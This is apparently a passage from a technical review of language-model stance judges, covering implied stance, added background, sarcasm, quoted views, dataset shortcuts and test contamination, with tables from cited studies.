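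Niu and Zhang conclude that many of these tweets lack the information needed to determine the label, such as the surrounding conversation. That is plausible, but the annotators also saw only the tweet, and at least 60% of them agreed on each label. Some of the missing information must therefore have been general knowledge that the annotators had and the model did not use.

### Explicit and implicit targets

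*Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared explicit and implicit targets in posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Explicit targets are specific things the text mentions, while implicit targets are abstract concepts the reader has to work out. The models had to name the targets in each post and then judge the stance toward each one. DeepSeek-V3 classified about 19% of the human-checked targets as implicit.

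The reported comparison covers two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. The one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a stance F1 of 70.9 on explicit targets and 63.5 on implicit ones. The other, Qwen2.5-7B, scored almost the same on both, with 64.1 on explicit targets and 63.9 on implicit ones.

The researchers scored stance only when a model had identified the target well enough, which probably excluded the hardest implicit cases. Qwen's scores therefore don't establish that implicit targets are as easy as explicit ones. On a combined measure of target identification, both models scored about 70 on explicit targets and 52 on implicit ones. The DeepSeek model's overall stance F1 of 79.3 is also hard to reconcile with its lower scores on both explicit and implicit targets.

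Most pipelines that score values give the judge the target, so it doesn't have to name it. The judge still has to recognise when a text is relevant to that target, and the lower identification scores suggest that this is harder for abstract concepts.

### Adding background information

Giving a judge the background knowledge it lacks seems an obvious way to help it recognize implied stance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MSME*, describe a tweet attacking "someone who has 3 homes" and a lucrative book deal for ranting about the rich. Asked for the tweet's stance on Bernie Sanders, a model answered "none" because the tweet didn't mention him, but a reader who knows about his houses and his campaigns against inequality can see that it is hostile.

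Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested whether outside information about the target helps language models detect stance, using eight models and three collections of tweets. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of model and collection with Wikipedia text about the target, and in 22 of them with text from a web search. Wikipedia text lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 74.1% to 71.6% on SemEval and from 64.1% to 55.0% on tweets about COVID-19 policies.

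One cause was that the models tended to adopt the stance of the added text. Nguyen and Kim had four of the models judge the added text's stance, then checked whether each model assigned that stance to more tweets when the text was in the prompt. On average, this happened in 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, and more of the resulting changes were wrong than right. Asking the models to reason step by step, with an explicit warning not to adopt the text's stance, did not solve the problem. In a value pipeline, an encyclopedia article that describes free speech favourably could make the judge label texts as supporting free speech when they don't.

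The macro F1 scores are less consistent. On P-Stance, a collection of tweets about Trump, Biden and Sanders, macro F1 rose for four of the eight models when Wikipedia text was added, even though accuracy fell for all of them. This may be an artefact of how macro F1 is calculated. P-Stance has no "none" label, but a few "none" answers can add a third class with an F1 of zero to the average. Eliminating those answers would raise macro F1 a lot without making the model much better at judging stance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and added text may affect newer ones less.

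Other kinds of background have had better results. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, gave four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters a short description of the target, written by GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt had no labelled examples, the description raised macro F1 by an average of 5.1 points on SemEval and 3.5 on the company merger tweets, but slightly lowered it on German tweets about COVID-19 measures. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote background for each tweet, average scores fell on all four collections. That background includes GPT-4o-mini's interpretation of the tweet, which may mislead the judging model if it is wrong.

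Adding the writer's biography improved stance detection on English COVID-19 tweets but worsened it on merger tweets. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (2026) reports much larger gains from summaries of a user's earlier posts, which raised accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 points. The highest accuracy was 74%, from a version of Grok-2. Such summaries help to identify a person's politics, which may differ from the stance of a single text.

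MSME searches the web and has the model select only the passages relevant to the text. The model also writes out what each label would mean for the target. These definitions matter for targets such as "The wife and daughter of the perpetrator faced cyberbullying", where "favor" could mean sympathy for the family or approval of the abuse. The dataset uses the second meaning, so the model defines "favor" as the view that the family deserved it.

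With GPT-3.5, the full method raised the SemEval average from 59.5 to 74.7 and macro F1 on Weibo comments from 48.3 to 68.5. An earlier method that supplied only brief background and explicit labels reached 68.3 on SemEval and 60.6 on Weibo, so a simple prompt can produce much of the gain. A prompt for judging stance on free criticism could, for example, say that "support" includes admiring people who defy censorship and "oppose" includes approving of their punishment.

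### Reasoning before choosing a label

Step-by-step reasoning has produced modest gains on ordinary test sets. In Li and colleagues' Weibo study, it raised stance F1 from 65.1 to 69.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 70.6 to 71.1 for DeepSeek-V3. In *LLM-Driven Implicit Target Augmentation and Fine-Grained Contextual Modeling*, Ji, Ning and colleagues (2025) used reasoning before classification, having several language models identify and vote on implicit targets, which they then added to a smaller classifier's training data. They report the best results to date on their benchmark.

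*Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella, 2025) uses a language model to extract the phrases that point toward each side before a trained classifier decides. In one example, a writer used to oppose nuclear power but now thinks it "should be in the mix". Separating the phrases lets a reviewer see whether the classifier relied on the old opinion or the new one.

The best evidence for reasoning with a recent model comes from Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection*. In their system, one copy of a model acts as a manager and assigns three to seven other copies to examine a text from different angles, such as indirect references or emotional tone. These copies write explanations without giving a label, and the manager reads them and chooses one. The macro F1 scores were:

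| Model | COVID-19, plain → system | SemEval, plain → system | P-Stance, plain → system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.1 → 86.1 | 80.1 → 82.8 | 87.6 → 86.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 → 81.3 | 80.2 → 82.9 | 86.4 → 86.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 67.8 → 76.0 | 77.2 → 80.8 | 81.9 → 85.5 |

Sabbaghan and colleagues attribute the larger gains on COVID-19 tweets to the many implied stances in that collection. But nearly all of Llama's gain came from one of the four targets, keeping schools closed, where its score rose from 38.2 to 82.5. Mistral's gain was similarly concentrated. The plain prompt may have led these models to confuse support for closing schools with support for opening them, which would be a problem with the target's wording more than with implied stance.

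These gains are compatible with the failures Niu and Zhang reported, because Sabbaghan and colleagues scored whole test sets, where a method can improve the average without solving the hardest cases. Their system also differs from a debate or a vote. On the COVID-19 tweets, Gemini scored 79.0, below the plain prompt, when the copies gave only labels and the majority won, and 85.3 when they also wrote explanations. Combining five ordinary answers gave 82.4, almost the same as the plain prompt. This agrees with Niu and Zhang's result for repeated answers.

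Two of the paper's examples show why a judge needs to infer some stances but not others. In one tweet, the writer tells Florida's governor to open his own offices if he wants schools open. The plain prompt gave "against" for school closures, but the system correctly classified the challenge as support for them. The other tweet complains about school fees and teachers' pay. The plain prompt again gave "against", while the system correctly gave "none". The paper gives no separate scores for implied and stated stances, so it remains unclear how often the system gets such cases right.

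## Sarcasm, irony and quoted views

A sarcastic writer states one position but means another, usually the opposite. Read literally, the invented comment "Wonderful, another law to protect ministers from jokes" welcomes the law and so opposes the value proposition "people should be free to criticise their government". Most readers would see that the writer is mocking the law and would label the comment "support". An automated judge that misses the sarcasm will probably label it "oppose", which distorts the overall score more than a wrong "neutral" would.

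*Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* (Riloff, Qadir and colleagues, 2013) studied a common form of sarcasm on Twitter, in which people claim to love something unpleasant. A program started with the word "love" and 35,000 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag, and learned lists of positive phrases and bad situations, such as "being ignored" and "waking up early". It then flagged any tweet with a positive verb phrase just before a bad situation. Of the flagged tweets, 70% were sarcastic, and some of the others came from people who really do like waking up early. The rule found only 9% of the sarcastic tweets.

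Niu and Zhang's difficulty index rates the mismatch between tone and stance, but such a mismatch isn't always sarcasm. Someone who writes that they are sad a candidate lost is sincere, even though the tone is negative and the stance is supportive.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Only the writer knows for certain whether a text was meant sarcastically. Most researchers have relied on hashtags or on other people's judgement, and the two often disagree. Riloff and colleagues took 1,600 tweets with a sarcasm hashtag, deleted the hashtag, and had annotators read each tweet on its own. The annotators judged only 713 (45%) to be sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, rechecked the tweets that were still online and found that 58% of those with a hashtag were labelled "not sarcastic". Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Latent-Optimized Adversarial Neural Transfer for Sarcasm Detection*,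 later described this share as "nearly half", although both counts put it above half.

This doesn't mean that most of the writers were sincere, because Riloff and colleagues had told the annotators to choose "not sarcastic" if they would need the earlier conversation to be sure. Without its hashtag, "The most boring hockey game ever" looks like an ordinary complaint. The annotators often disagreed with the hashtags but agreed well with each other (kappa was at least 0.80 for each pair). Hashtags aren't fully reliable either, since people also use them to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

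Oprea and Magdy instead asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones of their own, explain the sarcastic one, and reword it sincerely. One user had thanked an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. The author had berated them there, which a stranger could hardly have guessed from the tweet. When three other people labelled each tweet, their majority label matched the writer's with an F1 of only 0.616. Sarcasm detectors that had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets scored at most 0.364 on this one.

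If a stance label records what an informed reader would infer, and not the writer's private view, the thank-you tweet counts as praise.

Readers also disagree about sarcasm. For *Mawqif-XT*, Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) had three people label 996 Arabic tweets for stance, sentiment and sarcasm. All three agreed about sarcasm on 80.4% of the tweets, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.526. Since every tweet is labeled for both stance and sarcasm, researchers could use this dataset to measure how well an automated judge detects stance in sarcastic tweets.

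Even a correct sarcasm label doesn't determine a text's stance. A linguist classified 64 of the 777 sarcastic tweets in iSarcasm as overstatements. Someone who calls a parking fine the worst crime in history is exaggerating but still opposes the fine. A pipeline that reversed the literal stance of every ironic text would wrongly record this as support for the fine.

### Training on sarcasm before stance

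Nkhata and Gauch (2025), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, tested whether a classifier gets better at stance if it first learns to detect sarcasm. They trained a BERT-based classifier on one of three sarcasm collections, then on stance. The stance data came from the SemEval tweets and from MPCHI, a set of sentences from web articles on five health questions, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds. The scores are SemEval averages:

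| Sarcasm training | SemEval | MPCHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.721 |
| 994 tweets | 0.775 | 0.724 |
| 6,520 posts from online debates | 0.626 | 0.508 |
| About 1 million Reddit comments | 0.638 | 0.508 |

Only the smallest collection helped. Nkhata and Gauch suggest it helped because its texts, like SemEval's, are short and come from Twitter. The MPCHI scores for the other two collections are identical on all five health questions, so one set of scores may be a copying error.

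According to the abstract, the sarcasm training corrected 85% of the texts that the classifier had got wrong. The body of the paper applies that figure only to the sarcastic texts among them. Most of these opposed the target, but the classifier had labelled them as supporting it because of their positive wording. The narrower claim is far more plausible, because correcting 85% of all errors would normally raise an F1 of 0.725 to above 0.9, unless the training also introduced many new errors. The paper gives no counts for either claim and doesn't report how many correct labels became wrong.

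It's also doubtful that the 85% reflects sarcasm alone. SemEval has no sarcasm labels, so the researchers had to decide which errors were sarcastic. Their example is "I like girls. They just need to know their place." The writer may well mean both sentences literally, and the second is enough to show opposition to the feminist movement, so this could be implied stance rather than sarcasm. The small gain on MPCHI, which contains little sarcasm, fits the idea that the training helped with sarcasm in particular. But training on any 994 labelled tweets might have helped with SemEval, and the researchers didn't test this.

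Nkhata, Hong and Gauch (2025), in *Sarcasm Detection as a Catalyst*, repeat the same results, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first. Its text gives the SemEval gain as 0.550, but its tables show 0.050. The new experiment trained the classifier on four targets and tested it on the fifth, with average scores of 0.691 on SemEval and 0.696 on MPCHI. The paper gives no matching scores without the sarcasm training, so we don't know how much that training contributed.

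### How language models score on sarcasm

*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models on six sarcasm datasets and concluded that fine-tuned encoders were still better overall. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the language models. On tweets labelled by their own writers, it found 89.5% of the sarcastic ones when given two examples, but only 37.0% of the tweets it flagged were sarcastic. Claude 3 Haiku found 97.4%, but only 16.4% of those it flagged were sarcastic.

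*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, on lines of dialogue. The models had to label each line as one of seven types of sarcasm, such as "deadpan" or "polite", or as "not sarcasm". The best macro F1 was 0.366, from Gemini 2.5, compared with 0.666 for a human annotator. Sarcasm is probably less of a problem for stance detection than this gap suggests, because a model can mistake polite sarcasm for deadpan and still choose the right side.

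The results for sincere lines are more relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 91.2% of them as sincere when prompted to reason step by step, but only 66.4% when prompted to compare the emotion of the line with that of its context. The second prompt made it better at identifying most types of sarcasm but also led to more false alarms. *SEVADE* (2025), which describes a detector made of several language model agents, reports that the detector's most common error was labelling sincere text as sarcastic. In one case, the agents treated a rhetorical question as a sign of sarcasm, though such questions are normal in debates. A stance judge that mistakes sincere praise for sarcasm will reverse a label that a literal reading would have got right.

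None of these three studies measured stance. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* examined 300 stance errors and found that 21% involved missed sarcasm and 29% involved reading too much into limited clues. An error could fall into more than one category. Because these shares describe only errors, they don't show how often a classifier correctly identifies the stance of a sarcastic text.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. On Li and colleagues' Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 made reversals on only 1.4% and 3.9% of the items, so missed sarcasm can explain errors of this kind on at most that share. The share could be higher in a collection with more sarcasm.

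### Quotation, reported speech, fiction and role play

A text can also contain a view that belongs to someone other than its writer. Unlike sarcasm, this doesn't usually mean that the writer holds the opposite view. The writer may reject the view, share it or only report it. In these invented examples, the target is again "people should be free to criticise their government":

| Form | Text | The writer's stance |
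|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Critics belong in jail," says the minister, who should be ashamed of himself. | support |
| Reported speech | The minister said that critics belong in jail. | neutral |
| Fiction | "Critics belong in jail," said the king, and he went back to his soup. | neutral, unless the rest of the story shows otherwise |
| Role play | Asked to play a censor, an AI model writes: "Critics belong in jail." | neutral |

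Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured a closely related error. They collected replies that rebut hateful or false posts, often by repeating part of the post. For example, one reply says it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". They asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation as using the language.

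GPT-4 did better when asked whether the reply itself was hateful or false, wrongly answering "yes" for 8.9% and 10.2% of the replies. It made this mistake on 15.8% of the replies where it had confused mention with use, but on only 4.5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Gligorić and colleagues note that people often omit quotation marks online, so punctuation isn't a reliable sign of whose view a text expresses.

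Reported speech can mislead an automated judge even when the writer takes no side. *PolitiSky24* (2025), which used DeepSeek-Chat-v3 to label users' stances in political posts on Bluesky, describes how the model systematically confused real support with neutral reporting that contained positive words.

Error rates for fiction and role play are hard to find, though both matter for pipelines that score AI models. Suppose a user asks a model to write a speech for a censor, and the judge sees only the speech. The judge would be right to label the speech as opposing free expression, but counting that label in the model's score would attribute the censor's view to the model. To avoid this, the pipeline can also show the judge the user's request and specify whose stance to label.

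### How missed sarcasm changes a score

Suppose that 60 of 100 texts support a proposition and 40 oppose it. The net score, support minus opposition as a share of all texts, is +0.20. The table shows what happens if a judge mislabels five of them:

| Errors | Labelled support | Labelled oppose | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | +0.20 |
| 3 supporting and 2 opposing texts reversed | 59 | 41 | +0.18 |
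| 5 opposing texts labelled neutral | 60 | 35 | +0.25 |
| 5 opposing texts reversed | 65 | 35 | +0.30 |
| 5 supporting texts reversed | 55 | 45 | +0.10 |

The judge is 95% accurate in every row with errors, but the net score ranges from +0.10 to +0.30. In the second row, the judge reverses 5% of the texts on each side, and the errors mostly cancel out. In the fourth row, only opponents are sarcastic, and the judge takes an eighth of their texts literally, which raises the net score by half.

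The direction of the error depends on whether people are mocking the target itself or something opposed to it. Riloff and colleagues observed that sarcastic tweets usually praise something bad, and much less often criticise something good. When the target is a law, missed sarcasm will therefore tend to make the law look more popular than it is. But when the target is free criticism of the government, missing sarcastic praise of a censorship law will make free criticism look less popular than it is.

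## Shortcuts in training data and leaked test sets

A classifier's test score will probably be higher than its accuracy on new texts if the classifier learned a cue that predicts the label only in one dataset (a shortcut). The same is true if the classifier is a language model that was trained on the test items and their labels (contamination).

### How a dataset teaches a shortcut

Suppose a researcher is training a classifier to judge whether texts support or oppose the proposition "people should be free to criticise their government". She takes 100 supporting texts from a journalists' union newsletter and 100 opposing texts from the letters page of a local newspaper. Union members call each other "colleagues", so the word appears in 80 of the supporting texts but only 5 of the opposing ones. A classifier that answers "support" when it sees "colleagues" and "oppose" when it doesn't will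 get 175 of the 200 texts right, or 87.5%, without using anything the texts say about criticising the government.

Setting aside some of the texts for testing won't reveal the problem, because the test texts come from the same two sources as the training texts. The shortcut fails only on texts from other sources. In parliamentary speeches, for example, members on both sides say "colleagues". If the word appears in 60 of 100 supporting speeches and 60 of 100 opposing ones, the same classifier will label 60 supporting and 40 opposing speeches correctly. That is 100 of 200, no better than guessing.

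### A reasoning test that rewarded the word "not"

A well-known example of a shortcut comes from a test of argument reasoning. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), a program reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The paper's own neural networks did no better than guessing in one set-up, and the paper concluded that looking at words or phrases was not enough to solve the task.

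Two years later, the encoder BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average for untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT could have reached this score by reasoning, because the items require background knowledge it had not been given. They looked for words that appeared in only one of the two warrants and found that "not" was the strongest cue. It appeared in only one warrant in 64% of items, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those.

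A rule that chooses the warrant with "not" and guesses on the remaining items would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test items alone, where the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, the rule would score about 52%. So "not" alone can't explain BERT's result, but the dataset had many weaker cues, including "is", "do", "will not" and "cannot".

To measure the combined effect of these cues, Niven and Kao removed parts of the input, much as a target-blind classifier is given text without its target. A reader must see both the reason and the claim to judge which warrant connects them, so a high score on incomplete input must come from something other than that judgment.

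| Input to BERT | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Claim, reason and warrants, on the adversarial test set | 53.3% | 50.5% |

Niven and Kao argue that the warrants account for 71 points, the reason adds 4, and the claim adds 2, for a total of 77. This sum is not very convincing, because gains from separate best runs don't have to add up, and the median run did worse with the reason included than with the warrants alone.

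The last row is better evidence. The adversarial test set includes a second copy of every item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right answer becomes the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct in one copy and wrong in the other, so cues in the warrants no longer predict the answer. The accuracy of BERT, trained on the original items, fell to chance. Kaushal and colleagues later rebuilt their merger tweets in a similar way.

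Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what it learned from these 1,210 training items, but an encoder might learn more from data without the cues. They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, because it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues. A more capable model can therefore find shortcuts that are harder to notice.

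### Seventeen argument datasets

The argument reasoning task was a single small dataset. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether the main datasets for finding arguments have the same problem. They reviewed 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024 and kept 17 in which each sentence could be labelled as an argument or not. The sources included student essays, medical abstracts, presidential debates, Wikipedia and Twitter. They drew 850 arguments and 850 other sentences from each dataset, so random guessing would score about 0.5 in macro F1.

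They fine-tuned four encoders: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP. WRAP had extra pre-training designed to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They trained each encoder on one dataset at a time and then tested it on the test sets of all 17.

When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best encoder scored 0.79 on average. Of the tests on unseen datasets, 97% scored below that average, 62% below 0.65, and 8% below 0.5. There were a few exceptions, such as BERT scoring 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific papers about sustainable development.

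Feger and colleagues tested what the encoders had learned by removing function words, discourse markers such as "because" and "therefore", and punctuation, which deleted about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly show what a sentence is about and give much less information about how its parts relate. An encoder that had learned to recognise the structure of an argument should do much worse on these sentences.

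The average macro F1 scores were:

| Encoder | Trained on one dataset | Same, words removed | Trained on 16 datasets | Same, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

When the models were trained on one dataset, removing the words changed the transfer scores of BERT and DistilBERT by at most 0.02 and left RoBERTa's unchanged. But these scores were already close to chance, so they had little room to fall. Scores from training and testing on the same dataset are more informative because they started much higher. On UKP, the collection of sentences about eight disputes, the best score fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. Across 16 of the 17 datasets, the average drop was about 0.05.

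In the remaining dataset, the label does depend on the deleted words, because its creators identified arguments by the markers "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best encoder scored 0.96 on the full sentences and 0.59 without these markers. The markers are also a shortcut, and encoders trained on this dataset scored at most 0.63 on any of the other datasets.

In the same study, training on 16 datasets and testing on the seventeenth raised every encoder's average. Removing words then hurt BERT and RoBERTa slightly more than before, which suggests they had begun to use sentence structure. The joint training also supplied many more sentences, so variety may not explain the whole gain. WRAP had the highest average in both set-ups and lost the most when words were removed, so its extra pre-training seems to have helped it use sentence structure. It did especially well on tweets,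 which it was designed for.

Shortcuts explain only part of the poor transfer, because the datasets also define "argument" differently. Eleven are labelled for claims, while UKP requires evidence or reasoning for or against a topic. "I'm for the curfew" could count as an argument in some of the claim datasets, but not in UKP. An encoder that learned one definition perfectly would still lose points under the other. Content words can also be legitimate evidence, since some arguments have no "because" or "therefore" and can only be recognised by their content.

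Feger and colleagues tested whether encoders can find arguments, not whether they can identify which side an argument takes, so their results are most relevant to pipelines that first filter out sentences without arguments. The closest comparison for stance is the merger tweets, where Conforti and colleagues' best system scored about half as well when it moved from health care to entertainment.

### How contamination raises a score

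A language model that is prompted rather than fine-tuned on a stance dataset has less opportunity to learn that dataset's shortcuts, though it may rely on others, such as sentiment or dialect. The greater risk is that the model's training data included the test. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) treats such contamination as one form of leakage, meaning any way a model can use information it shouldn't have during a test.

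The effect on a score is easy to calculate if a model has memorised some of the labels. Let *a* be its accuracy on items it hasn't seen and *m* the share of test items whose labels it remembers. If the remembered items are no easier or harder than the others, the measured accuracy is

a + m(1 − a)

A judge with a true accuracy of 75% that has memorized a fifth of the test labels would score 80%. A judge with a true accuracy of 78% that has memorized none of them would score lower, even though it would be the better choice for a pipeline.

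Researchers can test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a test item and checking whether it completes the rest exactly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* uses a maths question containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". If a model continues "Jerica is" with exactly the remaining words, it has very likely seen the question. Other methods use the probabilities a model assigns to the words of a test item. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites research showing that these signals can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can alter the verdict. Memorisation is hardest to detect in closed models, whose developers don't disclose the training data.

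### ChatGPT and the 2016 tweets

Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, studied one way a test could leak. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, other researchers had reported excellent results from it on the SemEval-2016 tweets and P-Stance. To run that test, they had to send the tweets to OpenAI, which used some of the text people submitted to improve later versions. Aiyappa and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two later versions, using the same prompt. These are the SemEval averages:

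| Target | Earlier study, late 2022 | 30 January 2023 version | 13 February 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 78.0 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Feminist movement | 72.6 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 59.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The January scores were 8 to 9 points higher than the earlier ones, which could mean ChatGPT had learned from the test tweets. But most of the gain had disappeared by February. On P-Stance, where only the February version could be tested, the score was just 0.26 points higher than the earlier one.

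A change in procedure could explain much of this pattern. In January, the researchers entered many tweets in the same chat, so earlier tweets and answers could influence later ones. In February, they started a new chat for each tweet. They also understood that the February updates affected speed and capacity, not the model itself. If so, the fall between January and February came from something other than new training, and the earlier rise may have too. They ran each test only once, so it is hard to tell how much the scores vary by chance.

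The comparison also can't detect an older leak. The SemEval data had been public since 2016, so even the first version of ChatGPT could have been trained on it. Aiyappa and colleagues say their result neither proves nor disproves contamination, and they make the stronger point that nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out.

### Searching the training data of an open model

With an open model, researchers can search the training data directly. Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL* for a Google model with 11 billion parameters. Its pre-training text is a public collection of web pages from April 2019. The P-Stance dataset contains tweets from the 2020 US election campaign, so it can't be in that collection.

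They searched the collection for lines that exactly matched a SemEval tweet, ignoring capitalization if necessary. They also looked up randomly chosen tweets in an index of the collection and searched the index for "#SemST", a hashtag attached to every tweet in the dataset. They found a web page announcing the competition but none of its data.

The abstract says the researchers made sure the model had not trained on the test data, but the appendix calls their searches "not complete proof". An exact search could miss a tweet that someone had quoted within a longer line or changed slightly.

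The model's instruction tuning also included stance detection on Spanish and Catalan tweets about Catalan independence, debate arguments on topics such as abortion, and the news statements about global warming from Luo, Card and Jurafsky's study. Aiyappa and colleagues still call their test "truly zero-shot" because this material contains no English tweets. More accurately, the model had been trained on the task but not on these tweets.

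The model scored 75.6 on the five main SemEval targets, well above the best competing team's 67.8. The researchers tried 54 combinations of prompt and instruction and reported the best one, so a user who chose a prompt in advance would probably score lower. Even so, the result makes it less likely that contamination is needed to explain good scores on SemEval, because this model could do well while showing no sign of having seen the tweets.

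### What leaked labels do to stance scores

In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a leak by creating one. They fine-tuned eight open models from 2024 or earlier, with 6 to 14 billion parameters, on the SemEval training tweets, then repeated the training with the test tweets and their labels included. The leak raised macro F1 by 5.2 to 11.6 points, about 8 on average.

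When the leak contained the tweets without their labels, macro F1 changed by at most 0.4 points. This matters for the ChatGPT study because the prompts sent to OpenAI contained tweets and targets but no correct labels. Labels could still have entered the training in other ways, for instance if OpenAI's annotators ranked several answers to the same prompt. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect of an ordinary leak, since a model should memorize a test set better when fine-tuned on it just before evaluation than when it appears on a single web page among billions.

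Zhao and colleagues also updated old test items. A language model extracted the people, places and organisations from each tweet, found recent events involving them in a news database, and rewrote the tweet around those events while keeping the original stance. The events happened after the newest open model in the study was released. Five researchers checked 50 rewritten tweets and judged 96% of the labels correct.

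Eleven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did substantially worse on the rewritten tweets than on the originals. Across the five language tasks in the study, scores fell by an average of 5.4 points for closed models and 3.6 for open ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more of the test data may have leaked into the closed models' training data.

But rewriting a tweet also makes its stance harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Recognising an implied stance may require information about the event, and these events happened after most or all of the models had finished training. Some of the new labels are also wrong. The drop therefore combines the effects of contamination, missing knowledge and labelling errors, which the study can't separate. A useful control would be to rewrite the tweets around older events covered in the models' training data.

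### Tests on newer stance data

Many recent studies use old public datasets. The three that Nguyen and Kim used in 2025 date from 2016 and 2021. In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on VAST, published in 2020, and on Chinese conversations published in 2025. They report no check for contamination. Both models scored too low on VAST to have memorised the whole test, but either could have memorised part of it.

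The best evidence of how models perform on new labels comes from StanceEval 2026, for which Albalawi and colleagues collected new labels for Arabic tweets, on targets absent from the training data. In the track on electric cars and a three-term school year, the winner, which combined several open models, scored 0.940 on the SemEval average and 0.879 in macro F1 over all three classes. JLShen, a team that used GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6, came second with 0.936. These models are unlikely to have seen the labels, so current models can evidently do well on some stance data without memorising the answers. The tweets may be older than the models, but Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that seeing text without labels makes little difference.

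The organisers removed entries that relied on hand-made labels for the test tweets or on repeated submissions designed to reveal the correct answers. The scores may still be too high, because some teams that stayed in the ranking also used information about the test set. JLShen used leaderboard scores to work out which labels its system was confusing. The team found that the system too often assigned a side to tweets with no stance, and adjusted its output, especially for the track on women driving, which the team won.

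Another team, Thakaa, adjusted its labels to match the published number of tweets in each class. About 70% of the tweets on the three-term school year opposed it, for example, so a team that knew the totals could change the labels it was least sure of to "against" until its totals matched. Someone building a real pipeline doesn't know these totals, and often builds it to estimate them. A 2024 Qwen model with a plain prompt and no examples scored 0.748 on the same track, but it was older and weaker than the winning systems, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much such adjustments helped.

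No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used stance data whose texts and labels are both known to be newer than a current model's training. Pipeline owners can run such a test themselves. If the pipeline scores an AI model's answers, those answers are often newer than the judge. When they are, neither the answers nor their labels can have been in the judge's training data. The owner can have people label a few hundred answers, keep the labels offline, and keep the test items out of the prompt's examples.

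The same labelled texts can help reveal shortcuts if they come from several sources, such as different AI models or different kinds of question. An owner who trains a classifier can hold out one source at a time, train on the rest, and test on the held-out source. An owner who uses a prompted judge can compare the error rates for each class across sources. A judge that does well on long, formal answers but often mislabels short ones may be relying on style, although the short answers may simply be harder to classify.

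## Biases of language models used as judges

A judge can give a text the same wrong label every time, and repeating the question only helps with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a judge labels each text "support" or "oppose" five times, and the majority label is used. If the judge gets a text wrong in 20% of runs, the majority label will be wrong about 6% of the time. If it gets a text wrong in 95% of runs, perhaps because angry wording misleads it, the majority label will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

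### Labels that change with a party's name

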